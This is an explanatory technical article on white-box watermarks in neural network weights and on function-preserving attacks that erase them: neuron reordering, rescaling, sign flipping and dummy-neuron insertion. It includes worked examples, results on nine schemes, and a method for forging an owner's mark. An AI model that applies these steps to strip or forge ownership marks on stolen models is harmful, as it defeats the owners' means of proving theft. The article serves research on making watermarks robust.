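# Neuron permutation and structural obfuscation against white-box watermark checks

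## What a white-box watermark is and what its checker reads

A white-box watermark is an ownership message that the maker of a neural network hides in the network's weights, or in the activity of its inner layers, and later reads back with a secret key. If a copy of the model turns up elsewhere, the maker can use the message to show where it came from. Reading the watermark requires full access to the inside of the model, which is what "white-box" means. The maker puts a black-box watermark in the model's behaviour instead, usually as prearranged odd answers to secret inputs, and can test for it by querying a running service.

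Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) proposed the first white-box scheme in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, when people had begun to publish models that could take weeks to train. Part of the appeal of a white-box mark is that it need not reduce accuracy. Black-box marks alter the training data and so change the function the model learns, which Wang and Kerschbaum (2021), in *RIGA*, think is hard to justify when the model diagnoses cancer. The weakness of the white-box approach is that many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs, and a thief can switch from one set to another.

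### Neurons, weights and a toy network

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is the part of a layer that produces one number in the new list. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, sometimes adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The most common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron's incoming weights are those it applies to the previous layer's outputs, and its outgoing weights are those the next layer applies to its output.

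A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show most of what follows:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 2 x2)
h2 = ReLU(3 x1 − x2)
output = 2 h1 + h2

The first neuron has incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weight 2. The second has incoming weights 3 and −1 and outgoing weight 1. At the input (1, 1) the hidden values are 3 and 2, so the output is 2×3 + 1×2 = 8. Listing the hidden neurons in the opposite order doesn't change the output.

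Image models mostly use convolutional layers, where a neuron is an output channel and its incoming weights form a filter that slides across the image. A filter has one small grid of weights for each input channel, and the input channels are the neurons of the previous layer. A layer with 64 filters, 64 input channels and 3 × 3 grids therefore has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights.

A batch normalization step usually sits between the convolution and the ReLU. *And Then There Were None* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2022) writes it as γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where each channel has its own μ, σ, γ and β. The mean μ and the spread σ are running statistics from training that stay fixed afterwards, while the scale γ and the shift β are learned directly. Several watermarking schemes hide their bits in γ.

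### Embedding a message and reading it back

Training adjusts the weights so as to shrink a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does its task. To embed a watermark the owner adds a second term to the loss, so that training minimizes

task loss + λ × watermark loss,

where λ sets how hard the second term pulls. Wang and Kerschbaum give a general form that covers most schemes. The secret key has two parts. One part determines which numbers to take out of the model, for instance the weights of layer 7, and the other determines how to turn those numbers into bits. The watermark loss is the distance between the bits that come out and the message the owner wants. The key stays fixed throughout and the weights move to fit it. This works because large networks have far more weights than their task needs, so training can usually find a setting that satisfies both terms.

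The extractor is a procedure that takes the chosen numbers and the key and returns bits. To check a suspect model, the owner runs the extractor on it and computes the bit error rate, which is the share of returned bits that differ from the message.

### The scheme of Uchida and colleagues

Almost every later scheme borrows something from this one. The owner picks one convolutional layer with L filters, each of which has an S × S grid of weights for each of the D input channels. Extraction then works as follows.

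1. Average the L filters, position by position. What remains is a single averaged filter with S × S × D numbers.
2. Flatten it into a list w.
3. Multiply w by a secret matrix X that has one row for each message bit and one column for each entry of w.
4. Take signs. A bit is 1 if its row gives a sum of zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

In the main experiment, the layer had 64 filters, 64 input channels and 3 × 3 grids, so w had 576 entries, and the message was 256 bits long. Uchida and colleagues tried three kinds of secret matrix. The first had a single 1 in each row, so each bit was stored in one averaged weight. The second had a 1 and a −1 in each row, so each bit was stored in the difference between two weights. The third had entries drawn at random from a normal distribution. The random matrix worked best. It gave a test error of 7.97%, compared with 8.04% without a watermark, and hardly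 changed the distribution of the weights. The other two gave errors of 8.21% and 8.37% and visibly distorted it. When the researchers adjusted the finished weights directly until every bit read correctly, instead of embedding the message during training, the test error rose to 10.57%.

All 256 bits of the watermark were still correct after further training on the same or a different image collection, and after the researchers set the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero. At 80%, two bits were wrong. In preliminary tests, embedding a second watermark on top of the first destroyed up to 30.9% of the original bits.

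Averaging over the filters in step 1 protects the watermark when the watermarked layer is reordered, but not when the layer before it is. Uchida and colleagues knew that the order of a layer's filters is arbitrary, provided the next layer's inputs follow the same order, and they averaged over the filters so that this order would not affect the extractor. The averaged filter still has one grid for each input channel, arranged in the order of the previous layer's neurons. If a thief swaps neurons 5 and 9 of the previous layer, he must also swap input channels 5 and 9 of the watermarked layer to keep the model working. This swaps nine entries of w with nine others, while the secret matrix X stays the same. If he shuffles all 64 neurons, nearly every column of X multiplies the wrong number, and the signs of the sums have little to do with the message.

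(Accounts of this differ. Yan and colleagues, in the experimental part of *And Then There Were None*, describe the average as running over the input channels, which would expose the order of the layer's own filters instead. The original paper averages over filters.)

In their discussion of future work, Uchida and colleagues name a related technique, network morphism, as a possibly severe attack. Network morphism is a set of methods for changing a network's shape while preserving its function.

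A similar extractor for the toy network takes the incoming weights of the two hidden neurons in order, (1, 2, 3, −1), and reads one bit from the sign of each of two differences. The first weight minus the third is 1 − 3 = −2, which is negative and gives the bit 0. The second minus the fourth is 2 − (−1) = 3, which is positive and gives the bit 1, so the message is 01. This extractor is simpler than any real scheme. It uses no averaging or training, and two bits are too few to prove anything, since one unrelated network in four would match them. But it finds weights by their position in a list, as the real schemes do, and that is the property that matters here.

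### Reading activations

Some schemes read the neurons' activations on particular inputs rather than the weights. The best known is *DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018). The owner runs a set of key inputs through the model, about 1% of the training data in the paper's experiments, and records the activations of one hidden layer. The owner then averages each neuron's activations over the inputs, multiplies the resulting list of means by a private random matrix, and applies a threshold to get bits. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) points out that this matrix plays the same role as X in the earlier scheme. During training, extra loss terms gather the activations of each class of images around a centre and move the chosen centres so that they yield the message. Because the average is taken over inputs and not over neurons, each entry in the list corresponds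 to one neuron, so reordering the watermarked layer itself is enough to scramble the reading.

### Reading passports

Passport schemes are meant to stop a thief who leaves a stolen model untouched and works backwards to a counterfeit key that extracts his own message. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, did this to the scheme of Uchida and colleagues in 50 seconds, with all 256 forged bits detected. Their response, DeepIPR, ties the key to the model's accuracy. A passport layer follows a convolution and applies a scale γ and a shift β to each channel, much as batch normalization does. The layer computes γ and β by running its filters over a secret passport, in practice a set of internal feature maps from images the owner has chosen, and averaging the result. Training forces each γ to take the sign the owner chose, which encodes one bit per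 channel. To check the watermark, the owner reads the string of signs and confirms that the model still performs well with the passport in place. With a counterfeit passport, accuracy on a ten-class image task fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing. The check depends on channel order in two ways, because the signs follow the order of the layer's filters and the passport has one map for each input channel. A later scheme in this family, *CHIP* (2025), adds a way to certify individual licensees without extensive retraining.

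Newer schemes generally still rely on position. *MeMark* (2026), a watermark for spiking networks (whose neurons communicate in pulses), stores the indices of the chosen neurons in its key. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) describes most white-box extractors as based on index or position.

### How many wrong bits are too many

An unrelated model gets about half the bits right by chance. Uchida and colleagues measured a bit error rate of 0.531 on a network with no watermark. A rate near 0.5 is the worst result an owner can get, since a rate of 1 would be almost as good as 0: the owner would be reading the opposite of the message. The threshold for detecting a watermark must lie somewhere between 0 and 0.5, and researchers set it at very different values.

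The threshold must be strict enough that a model trained without access to the marked one does not pass as carrying the mark, a requirement that Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, call integrity. Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, set a strict threshold to stop forgers, requiring at least 226 of 256 bits (88.28%) to match. Their formula gives a forger who guesses a success probability of about 2^−126, slightly above the 2^−128 they state.

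Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, tested nine published schemes covering the three families, and much of the evidence on structural attacks comes from these nine. The thresholds in that paper are much more lenient.

| Scheme | Family | What the extractor reads | Highest bit error rate that still passes |
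|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | weights | averaged filter of one layer | 43.86% |
| RIGA | weights | weights of one layer, through a trained network in place of the matrix | 42.74% |
| IPR-GAN | weights | signs of the normalization scales in an image generator | 41.96% |
| Greedy Residuals | weights | signs of averages over the largest pooled weights | 43.77% |
| Lottery Verification | weights | pattern of weights that a pruned network keeps, as a QR code | 34.50% |
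| DeepSigns | activations | mean activations on key inputs | 42.68% |
| IPR-IC | activations | signs of the hidden state in a captioning network | 46.22% |
| DeepIPR | passport | signs of the computed scales, and accuracy | 46.26% |
| Passport-Aware Normalization | passport | signs of scales after a further small network, and accuracy | 45.79% |

To compare schemes, Yan and colleagues also rescale the error rates so that each scheme's threshold is 50%. A rescaled rate above 50% means the watermark is gone, whatever the raw rate was.

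The threshold determines how many watermark bits an attack has to corrupt. Under the thresholds in the table, a thief must raise the error rate most of the way to the 50% expected from random guessing before the check fails, whereas 31 wrong bits out of 256 would be enough under the rule of Yao and colleagues.

### The thief and the dispute

The thief in these experiments has a complete copy of the weights and little else. *And Then There Were None* sets three conditions for a strong attack. The altered model must work as well as the original. The thief has no training data, not even similar data. He also does not know which scheme the owner used, or whether there is a watermark at all. The 2023 study adds that he will not use anything close to the amount of computation that training takes. The limits on data and computation make economic sense, because someone with the data and the machines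 could train his own model and would not need to steal one.

The older ways of removing a watermark each break at least one of these conditions. Pruning has to set so many weights to zero that accuracy suffers. Fine-tuning needs data, and overwriting needs knowledge of the scheme. Distillation, in which the thief trains a fresh model to imitate the stolen one, needs a lot of computing and usually data. A thief with those resources can still use it to defeat any white-box watermark of this kind because, as Wang and Kerschbaum concede, a mark with no effect on the outputs cannot pass to a model that learns from the outputs alone. A function-preserving change meets all the conditions and takes a little arithmetic on the weights.

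Yao and colleagues assume a better-equipped thief, who has the original training data and knows which layers carry the message. They limit only the thief's computing power. A defence that works against the weaker thief may fail against this one.

White-box checking is usually proposed as a second step, because a thief will normally run a stolen model behind a service that returns only answers. Fan and colleagues describe a version of DeepIPR that also carries a black-box mark. The owner first queries the suspect service remotely, then moves to the passport check once the answers support a claim. In the 2023 study, Yan and colleagues expect law enforcement to obtain the weights at that point. The accused will have had unrestricted access to them until then.

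## Reordering, rescaling and sign-flipping neurons

A thief can scramble a watermark without changing what the model does by reordering a layer's neurons, rescaling them, or flipping the signs of their weights. Each edit changes the numbers a watermark extractor reads, but a matching edit in the same layer or the next cancels its effect on the output. *Cracking White-box DNN Watermarks via Invariant Neuron Transforms* (Yan, Pan et al., 2022; also titled *And Then There Were None*) proves this for convolutional networks and combines the edits into an attack on nine published schemes.

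### Reordering

A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = W2 ReLU(W1 x).

W1 has one row for each hidden neuron, holding its incoming weights, and W2 has one column for each hidden neuron, holding its outgoing weights. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying W1 by P from the left reorders its rows. Multiplying W2 by the transpose Pᵀ from the right reorders its columns to match. The thief's network is then

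W2 Pᵀ ReLU(P W1 x).

ReLU acts on each entry of a list separately, so reordering the list before applying ReLU gives the same result as reordering it afterward, and ReLU(P z) = P ReLU(z). W2 Pᵀ ReLU(P W1 x) therefore equals W2 Pᵀ P ReLU(W1 x). Since Pᵀ P is the identity matrix, this is W2 ReLU(W1 x), the original function. If the first layer has a bias b, it becomes P b.

In a deeper network, the thief does this to every hidden layer, with a new permutation for each. In a convolutional layer, the filters correspond to the rows, and the next layer's input channels correspond to the columns. Only the network's inputs and final outputs must keep their order, because the colour channels of an image and the class labels have fixed positions.

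Swapping the two neurons of the toy network changes the list of incoming weights from (1, 2, 3, −1) to (3, −1, 1, 2). The extractor now computes 3 − 1 = 2 and −1 − 2 = −3, so it returns 10 instead of 01. For the input (1, 1), the hidden values are now 2 and 3 and the outgoing weights are 1 and 2, so the output is still 1×2 + 2×3 = 8.

An owner could try both orders of a two-neuron layer, but a layer of 512 neurons has 512! orders, about 10^1166, which is too many to search exhaustively. The owner can instead match neurons one at a time, which takes far less computation and is the idea behind realignment.

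### Rescaling

For any positive number a, ReLU(a z) = a ReLU(z). If z is positive both sides equal a z, and if z is negative both are zero. Let D be a diagonal matrix with one positive factor for each neuron. Then

W2 D⁻¹ ReLU(D W1 x) = W2 D⁻¹ D ReLU(W1 x) = W2 ReLU(W1 x).

The factors have to be positive. With a = −1 and z = 3, the left side of the rule gives 0 and the right side gives −3.

In the toy network, suppose the thief multiplies the first neuron's incoming weights by 4 and divides its outgoing weight by 4. The list becomes (4, 8, 3, −1), the differences are 1 and 9, and the extractor returns 11. The hidden values at (1, 1) are 12 and 2, the outgoing weights are 0.5 and 1, and the output is 6 + 2 = 8.

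### Flipping signs

Batch normalization makes room for negative factors too. For one channel, a convolution followed by batch normalization computes

γ(w·x + b − μ)/σ + β,

where w holds the channel's incoming weights and b is its bias. The thief negates w, b, the running mean μ and the scale γ, and leaves σ and β as they are:

(−γ)(−w·x − b + μ)/σ + β.

The two minus signs cancel, and the ReLU receives the same number as before. For a whole layer, let S be a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s, and let Γ and Σ be diagonal matrices of the γ and σ values. Diagonal matrices commute and S S is the identity, so

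Γ S Σ⁻¹(S W x + S b − S μ) + β = Γ Σ⁻¹(W x + b − μ) + β.

A sign flip therefore needs no change to the next layer.

We can try this on the toy network by giving the first neuron a batch normalization that does nothing, with γ = σ = 1 and μ = β = 0. After the flip, its incoming weights are −1 and −2 and its γ is −1. The extractor reads (−1, −2, 3, −1), computes −4 and −1, and returns 00, while the network still outputs 8. With one edit of each kind, the thief can turn 01 into each of the other three possible messages.

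The same formula shows how rescaling works in a normalized layer. Yan and colleagues multiply w, b, μ, σ, γ and β by the same positive λ. The factors on the first four cancel inside the normalization. Those on γ and β multiply the neuron's output by λ, and dividing the next layer's weights by λ compensates for this.

### Which networks allow which edit

Reordering has fewer requirements than rescaling or sign-flipping. It works with any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, as long as the reordered neurons are of the same kind. Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, call such neurons homogeneous, meaning that they have the same form and the same connections to earlier layers.

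Rescaling requires an activation function whose output scales by the same positive factor as its input. ReLU and its "leaky" variants, which shrink negative numbers instead of zeroing them, have this property, but the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, does not. In spiking networks, a neuron fires only when its input crosses a threshold, so the threshold must be scaled too. In *MeMark*, scaling a layer but not its threshold changed the model's raw outputs by as much as 5.1, while scaling both together preserved the function.

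Yan and colleagues also list tanh among the functions that allow rescaling, which is a mistake because tanh(2) is about 0.96, while 2 tanh(1) is about 1.52. Tanh does allow a sign flip without any normalization, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The thief negates a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together. The attack uses this sign flip on the captioning network among the nine schemes.

Other kinds of normalization restrict the thief more than batch normalization does. Group normalization divides the channels into groups and computes μ and σ for each group on every input. If a thief flips a single channel, the group's mean shifts and every other channel in the group changes, so he has to flip the whole group. Layer normalization treats the entire layer as one group, and instance normalization makes each channel its own group.

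| Normalization | Permitted orders | Factors on the incoming weights | Sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | any | one per channel | channel by channel |
| Instance | any | one per channel | channel by channel |
| Group | any order within a group, and groups may trade places whole | one per group | whole groups |
| Layer | any | one for the layer | the whole layer |

The third column covers only the weights before the normalization. The learned γ and β come after it, so the thief can still scale each channel by its own factor there and undo the scaling in the next layer.

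Residual networks impose a different constraint. A residual block passes its input through two convolutions and then adds the result, channel by channel, to a shortcut from the block's input. The thief can reorder and rescale the first convolution freely, since the second can undo the changes. The output of the second convolution has to match the shortcut, so both need the same order and scaling factors. If the shortcut passes the input along unchanged, the block's input must match too, so consecutive blocks of this kind must all share the same order and factors. Sign flips inside a normalized convolution avoid this constraint because they don't affect its normalized output. Inception networks, which run several convolutions side by side and concatenate the results, are easier for the thief, who can treat each branch separately and then adjust the weights that read the combined output.

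In exact arithmetic, the altered model gives the same outputs as the original, but on a computer, adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. After a permutation, *MeMark*'s raw outputs changed by at most 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. Yan and colleagues drew their scale factors from the powers of two between 1 and 65,536, because binary hardware can normally multiply by a power of two without rounding.

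### Order, magnitude and sign

Yan and colleagues traced the weakness of the nine schemes to what they call intrinsic locality. The bits an extractor returns depend on each selected number's position in the group, absolute value and sign. Each of the three edits changes one of these.

Most extractors begin by averaging the weights, but only along some dimensions, so the result still depends partly on neuron order. Averaging also doesn't protect against rescaling or sign-flipping filters, since both change the average. Some designers considered neuron order but still left the extractor exposed to reordering. For example, RIGA sorts the marked weights when it trains them to look like those of an unmarked model, but its extractor reads them unsorted.

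### The combined attack and its results

Layer by layer, the thief picks a random order for the neurons and a random positive factor and sign for each one, then reorders, rescales and flips them accordingly. Each step produces an equivalent model, so the final model is equivalent to the original. The attack covers every layer, so the thief does not need to know where the watermark is.

To test the attack, the researchers ran the published code of all nine schemes with its original settings and embedded the phrase "this is my signature". Every watermark had a bit error rate of 0 before the attack. The table gives the rates afterwards, in percent.

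| Scheme | Model and data | Task score, before and after | Reordering | Rescaling | Sign flip | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.55% | 54.38 | 46.88 | 66.25 | 50.63 |
| RIGA | Inception-v3, CelebA | 95.90% | 33.66 | 44.18 | 52.03 | 49.78 |
| IPR-GAN | DCGAN, CUB200 | 54.33 (FID) | 46.88 | 0 | 50 | 52.46 |
| Greedy Residuals | ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 55.05% | 47.66 | 2.73 | 51.95 | 52.34 |
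| Lottery Verification | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 66.40% | 48.39 | 0 | 0 | 48.39 |
| DeepSigns | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 89.94% | 51.88 | 47.50 | 59.38 | 50.63 |
| IPR-IC | ResNet-50 with LSTM, COCO | 72.06 (BLEU-1) | 48.13 | 0 | 50 | 51.25 |
| DeepIPR | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 67.94% | 50.43 | 48.28 | 50 | 52.15 |
| Passport-Aware Normalization | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.78% | 50.54 | 22.05 | 44.77 | 51.73 |

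The task score is accuracy except in two rows. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, and BLEU-1 measures how many words a caption shares with human captions. No score changed in the second decimal place. (A few figures in the paper's text differ slightly from its table, and the text describes the Lottery Verification model as a ResNet-20.)

Of the three edits, only reordering damaged all nine schemes by itself. Under the lenient limits from the same group's 2023 study, reordering alone removes eight of the watermarks, but RIGA's would survive because 33.66% is below its limit of 42.74%. The three edits together push every scheme past its limit.

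Small differences from 50% mean little. The phrase has 20 characters, or 160 bits, and the error rate of a random guess on 160 bits typically differs from 50% by about 4 percentage points. The 66.25% error rate for the sign flip on the first scheme is about four times as far from 50%, probably because the signs were drawn unevenly. If the thief happens to negate more than half of the filters, the new average tends to have the opposite sign from the old one, and many bits reverse together. An owner who noticed this could treat it as a trace of the original message, so a careful thief would try to negate half of the filters or combine the flip with the other edits.

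The table shows zeros for IPR-GAN and IPR-IC because they read only signs, which positive factors never change. It also shows zero for Lottery Verification, which reads which weights a pruned network has kept, because rescaling and sign-flipping leave zero weights at zero. For Greedy Residuals, 2.73% amounts to 7 wrong bits out of 256. The scheme derives these 256 bits from the owner's identity with RSA encryption, so even a few wrong bits can prevent a match with that identity, as Yan and colleagues point out.

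### How the edits break three of the schemes

Uchida and colleagues average the weights across filters, so reordering can affect their watermark only by changing the order of the input channels. A watermark in the network's first layer would therefore be immune to reordering, because its input channels are the red, green and blue of the image. Rescaling and sign-flipping would still affect it.

If the thief multiplied every filter by the same positive number, all the extractor's sums would be multiplied by that number and their signs wouldn't change. Using a different factor for each filter turns the plain average into a weighted one, and factors of up to 65,536 let a few filters dominate it. This probably explains why rescaling fewer than 10% of the neurons erased the mark, while reordering and sign flips had to cover more of them. Factors that large also make the tampering obvious to anyone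 who inspects the weights.

Lukas and colleagues observed that negating every filter would make all of this scheme's bits wrong but would significantly reduce the model's accuracy. They therefore built a milder attack, weight shifting, which moves each filter partway in the direction opposite to the average, adds noise and then fine-tunes the model to repair it. Where batch normalization follows the convolution, the thief can fully negate the filters and repair the model without fine-tuning by changing the signs of γ and μ.

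DeepSigns reads one mean activation per neuron, so reordering the neurons in the marked layer scrambles the order of those means. Rescaling multiplies each mean by that neuron's factor. A sign flip changes only the convolution's output before batch normalization, so an owner who read the activations after batch normalization would not notice it.

**Passports.** In DeepIPR, γ and β come from running the filters over the secret passport, so if the thief flips the signs of the filters, the passport yields −γ and −β. The sign of γ is what the flip requires, but β should have stayed the same, and the layer computes

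γ(w·x + b − μ)/σ − β.

The bits come out reversed and the shift has the wrong sign. The thief's copy is unaffected because it uses ordinary stored values of γ and β that he has adjusted himself. Reordering and rescaling cause errors in the next layer, where the input channels have been moved or rescaled to match the previous layer but the passport's maps keep their original order and scale.

The owner's check fails on both the watermark bits and the accuracy. Accuracy with the passport fell from 67.89% to 1.77% after reordering, 1.13% after rescaling, 4.91% after sign flips and 0.30% after all three, on a task where guessing gives 1%. Tying the watermark to accuracy thus gives the thief a second way to make the genuine passport fail. For Passport-Aware Normalization, altering one neuron in sixteen was enough to reduce accuracy with the passport to 1%, though only 8.04% of the bits were wrong.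 Altering half the neurons raised the bit error rate to 45.83%, which is close to chance.

Yan and colleagues also describe a way to forge a mark. The thief chooses the signs so that the γ values encode his own signature, instead of drawing them at random. The model works as well as before, but the real owner's check fails and the thief's succeeds. They give DeepIPR as the example, but it uses group normalization, where the thief can flip only whole groups at a time and so could not write an arbitrary string with sign flips alone. He could do so in a batch-normalized network, because each channel can be flipped independently.

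### Who described the attack first

Yan and colleagues present their work as the first effective removal attack on almost all white-box schemes. Reordering is an older attack, but they were the first of these researchers to chain it with rescaling and sign-flipping and to test all three so widely.

Uchida and colleagues allowed for the arbitrary order of filters in 2017 but did not list reordering among the attacks they expected. In March 2021, Lv, Li and colleagues reported in *HufuNet* that their watermark withstood "functionality-equivalent" attacks, which they listed as structure adjustment, parameter adjustment and channel expansion. Researchers were therefore already discussing attacks that preserve a network's function, although the list does not include reordering by name.

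Lukas and colleagues (August 2021) were the first in this line of work to explicitly test reordering as a removal attack. They call it feature permutation and designed it against DeepSigns, the only one of the eleven schemes they tested that it broke. Because it took almost no compute and did not change accuracy, they added it to every attack that preprocesses the model's inputs. *DeepEclipse* (Pegoraro, Kumari and colleagues, 2024) credits feature permutation to Lukas and colleagues. Its comparison of attacks lists feature permutation as needing training data and retraining, but it needs neither.

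In December 2021 Li, Wang and Zhu named the attack neuron permutation, citing Lukas and colleagues as its source, and showed that it worked more broadly. They tested four schemes on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50: Uchida and colleagues' scheme, Fan and colleagues' scheme, Greedy Residuals, and MTLSign, which trains the watermark as a second task. After the attack, 0.0% of ownership checks succeeded for each scheme. The paper by Yan and colleagues followed on 30 April 2022, and its conference version appeared at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2023.

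These accounts disagree about the oldest scheme. Lukas and colleagues found that it withstood reordering, which they attributed to its averaging over filters. Yan and colleagues call this "a false sense of robustness". The likely explanation is that Lukas and colleagues shuffled only the marked layer, where the average protects the message, while Yan and colleagues also shuffled the preceding layer. Li and colleagues put watermarks in both the second and third layers, so their shuffle of the second would have disturbed the input channels of the third.

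### What later work changed

Yan and colleagues considered undoing the edits before checking for the watermark. They thought the combination of three successive edits would make this difficult, and that a thief could make it harder still by fine-tuning or pruning the model afterwards. They also suggested that owners sort the chosen weights before embedding the watermark, so that the order could be restored later.

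Undoing the edits has proved more practical than expected. Li and colleagues had already proposed a way to restore the order of neurons, and *Find the Lady* (2023) recovered the watermark of Uchida and colleagues by resynchronizing a permuted network. The error rates in the table therefore apply when an owner runs the published extractor directly on the altered weights, and repairing the model first can make them much lower.

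Other researchers changed the watermark instead. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) stores its message in frequency components of the filters and detected it every time after randomly reordering the marked filters. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) encodes the mark in function-preserving edits to transformers, the networks behind language models.

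A reordered layer still has as many neurons as the owner's copy, so each neuron has exactly one counterpart. In 2023, Yan, Pan and colleagues broke this one-to-one match by inserting dummy neurons. More recent tests combine the methods. The stronger attack in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* adds explicit reordering and rescaling to the inserted structure, which obscures which channel is which.

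## Adding dummy neurons and changing layer shapes

A thief can also change how many neurons a layer has. In a 2023 USENIX Security paper, Yan and colleagues insert "dummy neurons", which leave the model's output unchanged for every input. They call this attack neural structural obfuscation. The watermarked layer then has more weights than the extractor's key covers, and the owner cannot easily tell which of them carried the message.

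### Zero neurons, cliques and splits

The simplest dummy neuron has all its outgoing weights set to zero, so its incoming weights can be anything. In the toy network, adding a third hidden neuron with incoming weights 7 and −4 and outgoing weight 0 leaves the output at 8. The thief can instead set the incoming weights and the bias to zero, so that the neuron always produces zero and its outgoing weights don't matter. Yan and colleagues call both versions NeuronZero. Anyone who looks for neurons whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero will find these dummy neurons and can delete them safely.

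A clique avoids the zeros. It is a group of two or more neurons that have identical incoming weights and whose outgoing weights sum to zero. Because the incoming weights match, every member has the same activation g. If v1, v2, …, vd are the members' outgoing weights, the next layer receives

v1 g + v2 g + … + vd g = (v1 + v2 + … + vd) g = 0.

Each v lists one weight for each neuron in the next layer, and the sum has to be zero in every position. In the toy network, the thief can add two neurons that each have incoming weights 1 and 1, and give one an outgoing weight of 5 and the other −5. At the input (1, 1) both have activation 2, so they contribute 10 and −10, and the output is still 8.

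A split replaces one of the model's own neurons with several copies. The copies keep its incoming weights, and their outgoing weights sum to the original outgoing weights. The first hidden neuron of the toy network has outgoing weight 2, so the thief can replace it with two copies whose outgoing weights are 3 and −1. At (1, 1) each copy has activation 3, and the output is still 3×3 − 1×3 + 1×2 = 8.

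Researchers had been widening networks in these ways for years, for legitimate purposes, before Yan and colleagues used the methods against watermarks. *Net2Net* (2015) describes copying a neuron and halving its outgoing weight so that a larger network can start training from what a smaller one has learned. *Network Morphism* (2016) covers widening with zero weights. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) uses the term "zero-type neurons" for neurons whose outgoing weights sum to zero.

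A thief has few other options. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, find only two ways to widen a layer without changing the function if we assume nothing about the activation function. The thief can copy a neuron and divide its outgoing weights among the copies, or add neurons whose outgoing weights sum to zero. With ReLU, the thief can also divide the incoming weights and copy the outgoing ones, but this is equivalent to the first method followed by a rescaling. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) also includes a neuron with zero incoming weights and a non-zero bias. Its output is constant, so the thief can subtract its contribution from the next layer's biases.

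### Two ways the check fails

The first way the watermark check can fail is by crashing. With 64 input channels, the averaged filter of Uchida and colleagues had 576 entries, one for each column of the secret matrix. If a thief adds 13 neurons (about 20%) to the layer before the marked one, the marked layer has 77 input channels and its averaged filter has 693 entries. The program stops because a matrix with 576 columns cannot multiply a list of 693 numbers. Yan and colleagues call this a "Shape Error" in their conference slides.

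The scheme averages over the filters in the marked layer, so adding dummy neurons to that layer itself does not cause this error. The dummy neurons can still corrupt the message, because their incoming weights enter the average.

Most of the other schemes crash for similar reasons. DeepSigns gets too many mean activations, IPR-GAN gets too many signs, and Lottery Verification gets a QR code of the wrong size. Of the nine schemes, only Greedy Residuals still runs as published, because it selects a fixed number of large values however many there are to choose from.

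A crash is a weak defence for an accused thief because the owner can explain it to a court and write a few lines of code to cut the layer back to its expected size. Deciding which neurons to cut is harder. Yan and colleagues tested a rule they call Max-First, which removes the neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are smallest on average until the layer has its original width. They took the idea from Greedy Residuals, where the large weights carry the message.

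Max-First fails on the toy network. The weights of each original neuron have an average absolute value of 5/3. For each clique neuron, with weights 1, 1 and ±5, the average is 7/3, so Max-First keeps the clique and deletes the entire original network. The extractor then reads (1, 1, 1, 1), and both differences are zero. If zero counts as positive, as it does for Uchida and colleagues, the message comes out as 11 instead of 01. The trimmed network outputs 0 for every input, which should at least warn the owner that Max-First removed the wrong neurons.

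The split does less damage. Its two copies have averages of 2 and 4/3, so Max-First deletes the second copy and leaves the original list (1, 2, 3, −1), which gives the correct message, 01. A split without disguised copies could therefore fail to corrupt the message, which is one reason for a thief to disguise them.

### Hiding the added neurons

Rescaling alone defeats the trimming rule here. If the thief multiplies the second copy's incoming weights by 4 and divides its outgoing weight by 4, the incoming weights become 4 and 8, the outgoing weight becomes −0.25, and the output is still 8. The average for this copy is now about 4.1, so Max-First keeps it and deletes the model's other neuron. The extractor then reads (1, 2, 4, 8), computes −3 and −6, and returns 00.

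Rescaling also hides unusually large weights in large cliques. The thief draws the outgoing weights of all members but one at random, from a distribution that resembles the model's own weights. The last member's outgoing weights must cancel the sum of the others, so in a clique of ten they are about three times the usual size before the thief scales them down. The thief then shuffles each widened layer so that the dummy neurons are not all at the end.

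A more obvious weakness of cliques and splits is that members of a group have identical incoming weights, or proportional ones after rescaling. Yan and colleagues deal with this by working from the last hidden layer back to the first. Suppose two clique members in the second hidden layer each apply a weight of 2 to the same neuron in the first. The thief then splits that neuron into two copies. One clique member can apply weights of 3 and −1 to the copies, while the other applies 0.5 and 1.5. The copies have equal activations, so only the sum of each member's two weights matters, and both members still receive the same input even though their incoming weights no longer match.

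*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) proves that in any network widened by copying, every copy of a neuron must take the same total weight from the copies of each neuron below it, but may divide that total among them in any way. The thief can't divide the weight in the first widened layer, because there are no copies below it, so an owner who wants to remove the dummy neurons can start there.

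Further training would also make the copies diverge. Sareen and colleagues show that when a neuron is split, the gradient for each copy's incoming weights is proportional to that copy's share of the outgoing weight, so copies with unequal shares change at different rates. But further training requires training data, which the thief in these experiments does not have.

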